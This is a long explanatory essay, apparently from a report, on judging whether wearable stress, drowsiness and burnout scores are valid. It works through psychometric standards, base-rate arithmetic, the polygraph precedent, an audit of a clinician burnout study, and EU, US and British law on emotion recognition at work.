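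| 7, 8, 7 | Correct silence, recorded as an outlier |
| 7, 8, 6 | Excluded, because the ratings seem unreliable |

To pass, a system must reach a minimum sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of drowsy episodes that produced a warning. The manufacturer calculates sensitivity for each participant and averages the results. Either the average must exceed 40% (35% on an open road), or the lower end of a 90% confidence interval must exceed 20% (17.5% on an open road). A system can therefore pass while missing more than half of all drowsy episodes. The Commission justifies modest requirements by citing the "relative immaturity of existing technologies" and the indirect way in which they measure drowsiness.

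A weak system can also pass by chance. Suppose each of ten participants has one drowsy episode, and the system detects only 30% of such episodes on average. It has about a 15% chance of detecting at least five, which is enough to pass in a simulator. On an open road, it needs only four, and its chance of passing rises to about 35%. More participants or more episodes would reduce this risk, but the regulation doesn't require them.

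The regulation sets no numerical limit on false alarms. Designers must "avoid or minimise" errors, but a system that beeped every five minutes would easily meet the sensitivity threshold. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the warnings or switch them off, which the regulation allows.

Even so, the regulation specifies who takes part in the test, what counts as a correct detection and how many are enough, so a buyer can find out what an approved system had to achieve. There is no equivalent for the "stress" readings on a watch.

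### Which state has the best check

Drowsiness can end in events that anyone can observe, such as eyes that stay shut or a car that leaves its lane. The EU test makes little use of such events and relies on self-ratings. Manufacturers may instead use EEG, PERCLOS or at least three experts rating video, but they have to show that their threshold matches the self-rated Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS).

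Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that the KSS is the wrong standard and that tests should measure how impaired the driver is. Optalert sells drowsiness detectors, so it has an interest in which standard is adopted. Its argument is still good, because sleepy people may misjudge their own sleepiness and the danger to other road users comes from impaired driving. But impairment has other causes, such as alcohol or phone use, so a test based on it would need to rule these out before attributing the impairment to drowsiness.

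Researchers can control a task's difficulty precisely, but difficulty alone doesn't determine mental workload, because the same task can overwhelm a trainee and bore an expert. Ratings and errors help to fill this gap when they agree. Attention is the hardest of the three states to verify, because a person can look at the teacher, respond to a signal or pass a test without having followed the lesson.

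If there is already a good independent measure to check a sensor against, however, the sensor may be redundant. *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state* (Brouwer, Zander and colleagues, 2015) includes the added value of such signals among the things researchers should consider. If a simulator already records every mistake a trainee pilot makes, an EEG cap that only agrees with that record adds expense but no information. The cap has to contribute something more, such as warning of an overload before the mistakes begin.

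### Cognitive tests over several months

Models can also be trained to predict scores on memory and reaction tests. In *Representation Matters in Longitudinal Affective Computing*, Matias, Haas and colleagues (2026) followed 82 adults aged 45 and over who wore a smartwatch for almost a year. About every three months, participants took cognitive tests and filled in questionnaires, which gave 21 outcomes. The researchers tried to predict these outcomes from heart rate, sleep, activity, weather and air pollution.

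The researchers compared models of people's scores with models of how much those scores had changed since the previous round. The models of change had the smaller error for all six moods and feelings, such as anxiety and stress. For the 15 cognitive outcomes, models of the scores themselves did best in ten cases when the researchers held out a round of testing. When they held out people, models of scores and models of absolute changes each did best in seven.

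It would be easy to conclude that the watch can track changes in mood. But the researchers measured error as a share of the original scale, and some quantities simply vary less than others. If scores are equally spread out in both rounds and have a correlation of r between them, then:

spread of changes = spread of scores × √(2 × (1 − r))

When the correlation between the first and second scores (r) is 0.9, the changes are less than half as spread out as the scores, so a program that always predicted the average change would look accurate. When r is 0.4, the changes are slightly more spread out than the scores and harder to predict. Whether changes or scores are predicted more accurately may therefore depend only on how stable the outcome is, and not on the watch.

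Holding out a round doesn't solve this for the cognitive scores, because the same people appear in the training data. A model could learn that someone with a certain age, education and resting heart rate usually does well, and predict that person's usual score without detecting any change.

The team's companion paper, *Digital biomarkers for brain health* (2026), compares the models with a simple baseline, the average across everyone. On new people, the models did significantly better on only three of the 21 outcomes: attention, cognitive flexibility and one test of verbal fluency. They did significantly worse on hostility, and there was no clear difference on the other 17. The models' inputs also included each person's age, which ranged from 45 to 77. Reactions slow with age, so age alone might predict scores on the attention test better than the average does.

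For attention and cognitive flexibility, the best models predicted scores, so those results concern differences between people. Verbal fluency is the one possible exception, because the change model did best there on new people. But with 21 outcomes tested at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant difference on average.

In *Predicting brain health with a smartwatch*, the University of Geneva nevertheless announced that such devices can "accurately predict emotional and cognitive fluctuations". To support that claim, the team would need to show that its predictions are more accurate than assuming each person will score about as usual, after allowing for improvement with practice. Neither paper reports that comparison.

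## The evidence needed before a score is used to decide about a person

A score is valid only for a particular interpretation and use, so one that is good enough for self-tracking may be unfit for deciding whom to promote. Under the *Standards* that the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other organisations, anyone who uses a score for a purpose its developer hasn't tested must justify that use. The table shows how much the claim that needs support differs between uses.

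| Use of the score | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|
| Self-tracking | The score rises and falls with something the wearer cares about |
| Hiring | Applicants' scores predict how well they later do the job |
| Discipline | This employee was in the state at the time in question |
| Grading | A pupil with a low attention score learned less |
| Diagnosis | People with high scores have the disorder when a clinician assesses them |

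Some measurement theorists object that this definition merges two separate questions, what a score means and whether anyone should act on it. A thermometer can measure a fever correctly even if the doctor then prescribes the wrong drug. Shepard (2016) defends the joint definition because designers build a test for a particular context, so researchers have to judge it in that context. The objection works well for skin conductance, which is the same quantity whoever uses it, but less well for stress, because what a "stress" score should measure depends partly on its use. A doctor may care about strain that has lasted for months, and a dispatcher about the next hour.

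### Five kinds of evidence

The Standards describe five sources of evidence: content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences. Developers need to support each claim that a use depends on, which doesn't always require all five sources. Strong support for one claim doesn't make up for a gap in another. The Standards were written with exams and questionnaires in mind, so applying them to a wristband requires some interpretation.

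Content evidence shows whether a measure covers what it is supposed to cover. One example in the Standards, which closely resembles a stress wristband, is a test meant to measure anxiety comprehensively that records only physiological reactions and omits emotions, thoughts and circumstances. The developer of a stress score would have to define stress, list the kinds that occur where people will wear the device, and show that the training data include them. The WESAD dataset includes stress from giving a speech and doing hard arithmetic, but none from a bullying supervisor or months of debt.

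Evidence about response processes shows whether a score is produced in the way it is supposed to be. In a mathematical reasoning exam, for example, examiners can check whether pupils are reasoning or just applying a memorised method. For a wristband that scores stress, the supposed process is that a stressful event affects the heart and skin through the nerves. A developer could test other explanations by recording people who talk, climb stairs or sit in a hot room without being stressed, and checking that their scores stay low. If human raters supply the labels, they need a similar check, because they might be responding to someone's accent or appearance.

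A developer can provide evidence of internal structure by showing that the parts of a score fit together as the theory predicts. If the score combines pulse, sweating and skin temperature, the developer should explain how these should change under stress, show that they change that way, and justify each one's weight. An app with separate scores for "stress" and "recovery" needs evidence that the scores measure different things, since both may be calculated from the same heartbeats. The structure should hold in every group of users, which is part of measurement invariance.

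Outsiders can't check any of this if the formula is secret. In *Testing Standards*, the National Council on Measurement in Education, which helped produce the Standards, lists the tension between proprietary algorithms and users' need to evaluate them among the issues in the 2014 revision. That concern was mainly about computer-scored essays and computer-based tests, but it applies equally to Garmin's stress score, which outside researchers can't reproduce.

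The most familiar kind of evidence is the score's relation to other variables. A developer compares the score with a criterion, such as how often a driver drifts out of lane, and has to show that the criterion is reliable and relevant. A correlation isn't enough to justify a cutoff. If a firm acts on scores above 60, it needs to know how people who score about 60 drive.

The Standards warn that studies of people with extreme scores usually can't show how strong a relationship is across the whole range. Stress studies have a similar problem when they compare only extreme situations, such as reading magazines and giving a speech to a panel, and leave out the mild annoyances common on most working days. Stress researchers also often say too little about their samples. Sathyanarayana and colleagues found that 37 of 134 stress-detection studies did not report how many men and women took part,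 and only four justified their sample size.

Evidence about consequences covers what happens when people use the score. A vendor that promises fewer accidents needs data on accidents. The Standards give the example of a test that correctly predicts which children will struggle in kindergarten. A school that used the test to keep those children out could still be making a mistake, because they might benefit most from going. Similarly, a wristband could correctly identify exhausted nurses, but a hospital that sent them home without pay could leave them worse off.

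A score can have harmful consequences and still be valid. Suppose more women than men lose shifts because of a fatigue score. If more of the women are exhausted, the score may be accurate, and the employer has a policy question to answer. But if the difference arises because hot flushes raise the women's skin conductance, the score is measuring something other than fatigue.

### From a reading to a decision

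The psychometrician Michael Kane proposed treating validation as an argument. The developer lists every inference between the original observation and the final decision, then tests the doubtful ones. The table shows the four usual inferences for an employer's stress wristband and gives a reason to doubt each one, drawn from research on similar devices.

| Inference | What the employer assumes | Reason for doubt |
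|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The device turns the signal into the right number | During seated arithmetic, HRV from one wristband correlated only 0.31 with HRV from an ECG |
| Generalisation | Recording on another day would give a similar number | Nurses' stress scores on any two days correlated at 0.14 |
| Extrapolation | The number reflects stress in ordinary life | Dutch students' scores barely rose when they reported more stress |
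| Decision | Acting on the number does more good than harm | Most alarms can be false when the state is rare |

These results come from different devices and groups, so they don't rule out any particular product. The low correlation between nurses' measurements on different days would matter to an employer who wanted to know which nurses are usually under strain, but not to one who wanted to know about a single shift.

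Kane's approach makes it harder to overlook a step that has no evidence when another step has plenty. For example, a company might have ten studies comparing its pulse readings with an ECG and none comparing its stress score with anything outside the laboratory. The approach also requires less evidence for more modest claims, so a company that claims only that its watch detects bodily arousal has less to prove than one that claims its watch detects distress. This is reasonable as long as the customer also treats the score only as a measure of arousal.

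### Whether the score adds anything to asking

Convergent evidence shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant evidence shows that it agrees less with measures of different things. Garmin's stress score did poorly on both in Van der Mee and colleagues' study, where it was linked to positive moods but not to negative ones.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in research that measures social concepts from text. Researchers calculate the distance between two documents in a language model's numerical representation and then call it "novelty" or "creativity". The paper calls this "measurement by renaming", because a large distance may just mean that the documents have different topics or styles. Its proposed remedy includes convergent and discriminant tests. The paper doesn't cover sensors, but calling a change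 in heartbeat "stress" carries the same risk.

A score can pass both tests and still be redundant. Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction that a measure provides beyond what is already available, and for stress the obvious alternative is to ask. With one existing measure and one new one, the extra share of variance explained is:

gain = (new measure's correlation with outcome − old measure's correlation with outcome × correlation between measures)² / (1 − correlation between measures²)

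In an invented example, a firm wants to predict employees' sick leave over the next six months. Answers to a single question have a correlation of 0.40 with later sick leave, so they explain 16% of its variance. A wristband score has a correlation of 0.25 with sick leave and 0.30 with the answers. Adding the score to the answers increases the proportion of variance explained by (0.25 − 0.40 × 0.30)² / (1 − 0.30²), or about 0.019. Giving every employee a wristband would therefore raise the explained variance from 16% to about 18%.

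If the wristband score predicted sick leave equally well but were unrelated to the answers, the gain would be 0.25², or about 6 percentage points.

The case for a sensor is strongest when people have reason to lie. Job applicants won't admit to being overwhelmed, so asking them would predict less and a wristband might add more. But the developer would have to test this on applicants with a job at stake, because volunteers in a study have no such reason to lie. Applicants could also learn to influence the sensor's readings, for example by slowing their breathing.

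### A medical scheme for digital sensors

Medical researchers have a separate scheme for evaluating wearables, which *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) divides into three stages. Verification tests the sensor on a bench, for example by shaking an accelerometer at a known rate and checking whether its readings are accurate, stable over time and the same on every unit. Analytical validation tests the algorithm on people, for example by comparing HRV from a watch with HRV from an ECG. Clinical validation tests whether the resulting measure identifies or predicts a meaningful state in a specified population and setting.

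A stress score is hard to take past the second stage because stress has no reference standard comparable to the ECG. Goldsack and colleagues conclude that developers need stronger clinical evidence when no such standard exists. The main clinical requirement they describe is a reproducible association with an outcome of interest. V3 also requires the measure to be accurate enough for its setting, which rules out judging an individual from an association as tiny as the one between Dutch students' watch scores and their reported stress, even if that association is reproducible.

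V3 and the Standards are each stricter in different places.

| Issue | Stricter scheme | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor quality | V3 | It has a separate stage for testing the hardware |
| Criteria for passing | V3 | Manufacturers should set them before verification begins |
| Other explanations for a score | Standards | Developers should look for irrelevant influences and for missing parts of the construct |
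| Differences between groups | Standards | Developers should check whether scores mean the same thing for each group |
| A new use by the buyer | Standards | The buyer has to justify it |
| Effects of using the score | Standards | V3 leaves clinical utility, such as better health, to a separate evaluation |

Neither scheme sets a general pass mark for accuracy. Under V3, the threshold depends on the intended use, while the Standards leave it to professional judgement, with more evidence expected when more is at stake. *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* advises buyers to give most weight to evidence that comes with complete data outsiders can examine, particularly for machine learning.

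*V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability* (Bakker, Barge and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth component to V3, usability validation, which tests whether the intended users can operate the device properly. The paper cites a Parkinson's disease study that lacked tremor data for half of its participants because someone had accidentally switched off a permission on the device. Developers should also plan for foreseeable misuse, including by people they did not design the product for. The Digital Medicine Society's *Introducing V3+* confirms that the original three stages are unchanged.

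The Standards are also under revision. AERA named the revision committee in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes an April session on the foundational chapters, which in the 2014 edition cover validity, reliability and fairness. At a related session on test development, scoring and test takers' rights, AERA and NCME presented major proposed changes and asked members for comments. In September 2026, NCME still presented the 2014 edition as current.

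### When the state is rare

Suppose a firm gives 1,000 workers a wristband that detects dangerous exhaustion, and 50 of them (5%) are dangerously exhausted. The device has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50. Its specificity, the share of unaffected people it does not flag, is also 80%, so it wrongly flags 190 of the other 950.

| | Exhausted | Not exhausted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
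| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged workers are exhausted, a positive predictive value of about 17%. The device classifies 80% of the workforce correctly, but a manager who assumes that a flag is 80% likely to be correct will be wrong about most of the people flagged. A device that never flagged anyone would have an accuracy of 95%.

The general formula is:

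positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

The base rate is how common the state is. With sensitivity and specificity both fixed at 80%, it makes an enormous difference:

| Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 4% |

Researchers often test models on data in which the state is common, such as laboratory sessions in which people are stressed a third of the time. The share of alarms that are correct can be far higher in such a test than in a workplace where the state is rarer, even if the device works equally well in both. At a base rate of 5%, the firm would need a specificity of about 96% for even half of its alarms to be correct.

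Daily monitoring makes false alarms harder to avoid. If an unaffected worker has a 20% chance of a false alarm each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in a five-day week is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A rule such as "speak to anyone who gets an alert this week" would then apply to most of the workforce.

A second test can make a positive result much more reliable. If the firm gives the 230 flagged workers another test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, and the test's errors are unrelated to the wristband's, 32 exhausted and 38 unaffected workers will still be flagged. The positive predictive value rises from 17% to 46%, but the firm now misses 18 exhausted workers instead of 10.

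Wearing the same wristband again may help much less. Suppose half of the 190 false alarms had a lasting cause, such as unusually sweaty skin. Those 95 people would get another false alarm, as would about 19 of the other 95. The second test would flag 32 exhausted and 114 unaffected workers, a positive predictive value of only 22%. A conversation with an occupational nurse is a better second check because the nurse is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a skin sensor.

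Whether the firm should act at all depends on how much harm each error does. Acting on all 230 flags does more good than harm only if the benefit of acting on one true case is more than 190 / 40, or 4.75, times the harm of one false alarm. In the next table, reaching an exhausted worker does 20 units of good, a needless offer of a confidential talk does 1 unit of harm, and a needless suspension does 10 units of harm.

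| Action | One check | Second check with independent errors | Second check with the same wristband |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Offer a confidential talk | +610 | +602 | +526 |
| Suspend the worker | −1,100 | +260 | −500 |

The firm can offer a talk straight away, because a second check would only miss some of the people who need a talk. Suspension is worthwhile only after an independent check, and only if that check costs less than 260 units. These figures assume that suspension helps an exhausted worker as much as a talk does, which may well be wrong. Adding everything up also hides who gains and who loses. The firm and the public may gain from fewer accidents, while a wrongly suspended worker loses a week's pay.

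### The polygraph as a precedent

The polygraph, or lie detector, is an older device for inferring a mental state from signals such as heart rate and sweating. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the same as the AUROC, so a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The Council did not expect the polygraph to be this accurate in screening.

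| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the strict setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. The Council concluded that the Department of Energy faced an unacceptable choice between falsely accusing too many people and missing too many threats.

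In the 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate the polygraph's accuracy, the test distinguished lies from truth at rates well above chance. But these studies concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, whereas in screening, polygraph examiners ask vague questions about a whole career. Participants in mock crimes also had little to lose. Examiners argued that real stakes would make the test more accurate, but the Council found no compelling theory or clear evidence for this.

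The Council's main explanation, which would apply to any stress wristband, is that fear of being disbelieved can affect the body much as lying does, so honest people can fail. The report cites evidence that this may particularly affect members of stigmatised groups. The Council also warns that examinees can deliberately alter every signal the polygraph records, and that too much confidence in the test can lead agencies to relax other security measures.

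Medicine uses imperfect screening tests, but usually follows them with a more accurate one. The polygraph had no such follow-up, so the Council advised that, if agencies used it for screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and not be a basis for personnel action. It accepted that polygraphs might still deter spies or prompt confessions, because those effects depend on people believing the test works. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* records a later cut in the department's programme, from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500.

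The comparison with wearables has limits. Exhaustion is far more common than espionage, so a larger share of alarms would be correct. Employers can also follow up an alarm by asking the worker or arranging a medical assessment. But the accuracy index in the Council's example, 0.90, is at least as good as many published results for stress and workload, so a good laboratory score is not enough to justify screening employees.

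### Auditing a burnout detector

*Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data*, published in October 2026, is presented as a pilot and feasibility study. It reports an AUROC of 0.88, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89%. Its aim is much more modest than showing that a watch can identify burnt-out staff, although a hospital manager might well conclude that from these figures.

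Researchers gave Garmin Venu 3 watches to 62 clinicians at Children's Mercy, a children's health system in Kansas City, for three months. Every six weeks, the clinicians filled in the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which asks about emotional exhaustion, detachment from patients and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Forty-one clinicians supplied enough data. The researchers classed 32 as at higher risk of burnout and nine as at lower risk, then trained a model to distinguish the two groups.

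The specificity of 89% means that the model was right about eight of the nine clinicians who weren't in the higher-risk group. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 100%. All 17 clinicians from the hospital division and all six clinicians who weren't white were in the higher-risk group, so the study can't be used to estimate how often the model would wrongly flag a hospital clinician, or a clinician who wasn't white, who wasn't burnt out.

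Workplace alone could explain much of the result. The other 24 clinicians worked at three urgent care sites, and six of the nine lower-risk people came from one of these, the North site. Classifying everyone as burnt out except the clinicians at North would have correctly identified 29 of the 32 higher-risk clinicians, the same 91% as the model, and six of the nine lower-risk ones. Scoring each clinician by the share of higher-risk clinicians at their site gives an AUROC of 0.90.

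This comparison favors the workplace rule, because the rule was derived from the same 41 people it is tested on. Still, it shows that the model could have achieved its results without detecting burnout. The jobs may involve different shifts and amounts of walking, and one of the three most influential features was how unevenly a person's walking distance was spread. To show that the watch adds anything, the researchers would have to compare clinicians at the same site.

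The accuracy figures are probably inflated too. The team calculated 756 features from each clinician's data and kept the 122 that differed between the groups with p < 0.10 in either of two statistical tests. If all 756 were useless, about 76 would still be expected to pass a single test at that threshold. The researchers describe selecting the features before cross-validation, apparently using data from all 41 clinicians, including the data later used for testing. Khan and colleagues showed with a watermelon how a step like this can make random labels look predictable. The burnout researchers acknowledge that their figures may be too high for other populations, and no one has yet tested their method on an outside group.

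The labels are also a problem for an employer. Because burnout has no accepted clinical cutoff, the researchers split each of the three subscales at the group's median. This puts about half of any workforce on the "high" side of each scale, however healthy or unhappy it is. The overall label must follow another rule, since a single median split would not put 32 of 41 people on one side, but that rule is not given in the main text.

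The high share of positive cases in the study also makes a flag seem more likely to be correct than it would be where burnout is less common. Of the 30 clinicians flagged, 29 were in the higher-risk group. If 20% of a workforce were burnt out and the model kept its sensitivity and specificity, about 67% of flags would be correct. If specificity were instead at the bottom of its confidence interval, 32% of flags would be correct.

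| Evidence | What the study supplies | What an employer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Labels from an established questionnaire on three aspects of burnout | A cutoff that means more than "high for this group" |
| Response processes | A ranking of the most influential features | Tests that separate burnout from job, shifts and exercise |
| Internal structure | A model for each aspect, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.89 | Evidence that the three scores are distinct |
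| Relations to other variables | Agreement with the questionnaire in 41 people | Tests on new people and sites, and a comparison with simply asking |
| Reliability | Data from one three-month period | Scores for the same people in another period |
| Consequences | A discussion of privacy and surveillance | A trial of what happens to the clinicians the system flags |
| Usability | 51 of 62 wore the watch enough, and some reported bulkiness or skin irritation | A fair way to treat people who can't or won't wear one |

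The researchers favor a watch because surveys take time and clinicians often don't notice burnout until it has happened. An early warning would be valuable, but this study could not test whether the watch provides one, because its watch data and questionnaires covered the same three months. A proper test would start with clinicians who are not yet burnt out and check whether the score predicts who burns out, and whether it does so better than their own questionnaire answers.

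The paper also cites a randomised trial in which the group using wearables had lower burnout and higher resilience after six months. Participants in that trial kept control of their own data, so the result supports giving clinicians a watch but not sending their scores to a manager. The questionnaires alone had already placed every participating hospital clinician in the higher-risk group, and an employer could respond by reviewing that division's workload without scoring anyone individually.

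## What laws and regulators require

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, apart from some medical and safety uses. An EU hospital that used AI to detect burnout in its staff would probably be breaking this law, even if the system were proven to work. The United States has no equivalent ban (The Irish Times, *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about*, 2026). Britain relies mainly on more general laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination.

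### What the EU bans

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. EU data protection law counts data as biometric only if they can confirm who someone is. The AI Act omits that condition, so a pulse recording can qualify even if it can't identify the person. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, lists heartbeats, EEG and typing rhythm as examples of biometric data.

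Since 2 February 2025, companies in the EU have not been allowed to sell or use AI that infers emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, unless it is for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission interprets the workplace ban as also covering job applicants, contractors and volunteers. A call centre can use AI to detect anger in its customers' voices, but not in its employees'.

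Recital 44 of the Act, which gives the reasons for the ban, mentions "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Wearables have all three problems. The recital's main example is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which applies more directly to faces and voices than to skin conductance. The recital also cites intrusiveness and the imbalance of power at work and in education. Better sensors wouldn't fix these, so the ban has no accuracy threshold above which a product becomes legal.

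### Fatigue, pain, keystrokes and text

The Commission's guidelines give examples of what counts as emotion recognition.

| What the AI does | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a driver's fatigue | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Detects pain | No | Pain is a physical state |
| Counts a newsreader's smiles | No | It doesn't infer a feeling from the smile |
| Infers from a frown that an employee is unhappy | Yes | It infers a feeling from the face |
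| Infers emotion from how someone types | Yes | Typing rhythm is biometric data |
| Infers emotion from the words of a text | No | The words aren't biometric data |

The AI Act's distinctions have little to do with accuracy. An employer could use software to look for anger in the wording of staff emails, but not in the rhythm of their typing, even if the typing were the better guide. Directive (EU) 2024/2831, a newer law on platform work such as food delivery through an app, goes further. It bars platforms from using automated systems to process any personal data on workers' emotional or psychological state, including data from what they write. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

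It is unclear whether the ban covers wearables that measure stress. Recital 18 names excitement, anger and shame among the emotions, and pain and fatigue among the physical states, but it doesn't mention stress. A company could therefore argue that its score measures "physiological stress" and isn't covered. However, under the guidelines, the safety exception does not permit general monitoring of stress levels at work, a limit that would be unnecessary if stress monitoring were already outside the ban. The guidelines are non-binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

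Mental workload is an even less clear case because it is neither an emotion in the usual sense nor a physical state like pain, and the guidelines don't give an example of it.

### The medical and safety exceptions

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a medical device with a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't count. Employers can't use the exceptions to measure general well-being, job satisfaction or motivation, and the guidelines rule out detecting burnout or depression at work. If the courts agree with the Commission, it would be illegal for an EU hospital to monitor its staff with the burnout detector tested on clinicians in Kansas City.

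An employer may measure anxiety or boredom if either creates a specific danger, for example when someone is operating dangerous machinery. The employer must then limit the monitoring to what is strictly necessary and check whether something less intrusive would work, and must not use the data to judge performance.

The exceptions set no minimum accuracy either, but accuracy has some effect on the necessity test. A wristband that misses most dangerous episodes is hard to defend as necessary, particularly if shorter shifts would prevent more accidents. The guidelines suggest that employers obtain a written expert opinion beforehand, which would be a good time to ask the expert for evidence from people doing that job.

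### Duties on other uses, and their delay

The AI Act allows emotion recognition outside work and education but classifies it as "high-risk". The manufacturer must therefore manage risks, train the system on relevant and sufficiently representative data, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that accuracy in the instructions. These duties are the closest the Act comes to requiring evidence that a stress score is valid.

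The EU AI Act doesn't specify what a stress score should agree with, so a manufacturer could report only how well its watch distinguishes giving a speech from resting. Technical standards could specify this, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

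The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes emotion recognition, partly because the standards were late. High-risk AI in certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Models already on sale when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as their design doesn't change significantly, so a company could launch a stress watch in November 2027 and go on selling it for years. The amendment did not relax the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education.

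Since 2 August 2026, organisations using emotion recognition have had to tell people about it by the time they are first exposed to it, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The duty applies whether or not the system works.

### The United States

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking workers or applicants to take a lie detector test. It covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices when someone uses them to judge honesty. A wristband that measures sweating during an interview is a lie detector if the employer uses the readings to decide whether an applicant is lying, but probably not if the employer uses the same readings to assess how well the applicant copes with pressure.

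The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using lie detectors on employees and job applicants. Like the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, it applies however accurate the device is. Government employers are exempt, and some private employers can use polygraphs, for example when investigating a specific theft. Even then, they can't dismiss someone on the test result alone.

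Discrimination law requires evidence for a hiring test only in some cases. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, if a test disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, describe how to validate such a test. To validate a stress score, an employer could show that applicants' scores are related to how well they later do the job. Because a stress score is an inference about mental processes, the guidelines wouldn't allow the employer to rely mainly on the test's resemblance to the job.

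As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. In the earlier skin conductance example, a detector flagged 10% of White people and about 28% of Black people. If an employer rejected everyone flagged, the pass rates would be 90% and about 72%, a ratio of about 0.80. The test would be right at the threshold even though it rejected Black applicants almost three times as often as White applicants. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can also count if they are statistically and practically significant.

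These rules prohibit discrimination, so they don't rule out every bad test. A wristband that produced random numbers would reject about the same share of every group, so the employer might never have to show that it worked. Enforcement has also weakened. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, though individuals can still sue.

The Americans with Disabilities Act separately limits when employers can require medical examinations. They can't require one before making a job offer, and can require one of current employees only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The rules are looser for voluntary health programmes. In guidance from 2000, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, listed signs that a test is medical. One is that it measures the body's response to a task instead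 of performance on the task, as most stress wristbands do. The Act also requires employers to justify a test that screens out disabled people, such as someone whose heart condition produces misleading scores.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a watch is a wellness product or a medical device largely by what its maker claims it is for. Under the FDA's general wellness policy, makers of low-risk products for relaxation or stress management don't have to submit evidence of accuracy before selling them. If the maker claims that the same watch diagnoses or treats an anxiety disorder, it becomes a medical device, and the FDA generally requires evidence to support the claim.

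Companies have an incentive to make vague claims, because a claim about "stress" needs less evidence than a precise claim about a disorder, even though it is harder to test. False advertising is still illegal, and the Federal Trade Commission can demand evidence for health claims, but it usually does so only after the product is on sale.

### Britain

In October 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, warned about technologies that analyse emotions from data such as heartbeats and skin moisture. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said "they may not work yet, or indeed ever", and that the ICO had not seen any that met data protection requirements.

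Despite the warning, a British employer may still use stress scores, but it must have a lawful reason to process them, assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high, and meet stricter conditions if the scores reveal something about health. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the ICO advises that consent is usually a poor basis, because employees may not feel free to refuse. In a report on neurotechnology the same year, the ICO warned that devices could discriminate against neurodivergent people if developers left them out of testing. Its 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics again addressed systems that infer emotions or intentions.

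Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, predictions don't all have to be right, but organisations should record them as predictions. An employer that writes "stressed" in someone's file will find the record harder to defend as accurate than one that writes "the wristband estimated high stress". Even with the second wording, a manager may well read the estimate as a fact.

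Under equality law, if a score puts a protected group at a disadvantage, the employer must also show that using it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. That would be difficult if the score doesn't predict anything relevant to the job.

### Four products under these rules

The table compares EU and US law for four products. The EU entries for stress and attention follow the Commission's interpretation.

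| Product | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stress watch bought by its wearer | Legal, with accuracy duties from December 2027 if it infers emotion | Legal, with no accuracy evidence needed before sale if it makes only wellness claims |
| Same watch, with scores sent to the employer | Banned whatever its accuracy, apart from medical and safety uses | No specific ban, but the employer may have to justify it under disability or discrimination law |
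| Drowsiness alarm in a lorry | Not emotion recognition, and new types need a warning system that passes a set test | No emotion or lie-detector ban, though disability law may limit how an employer uses it |
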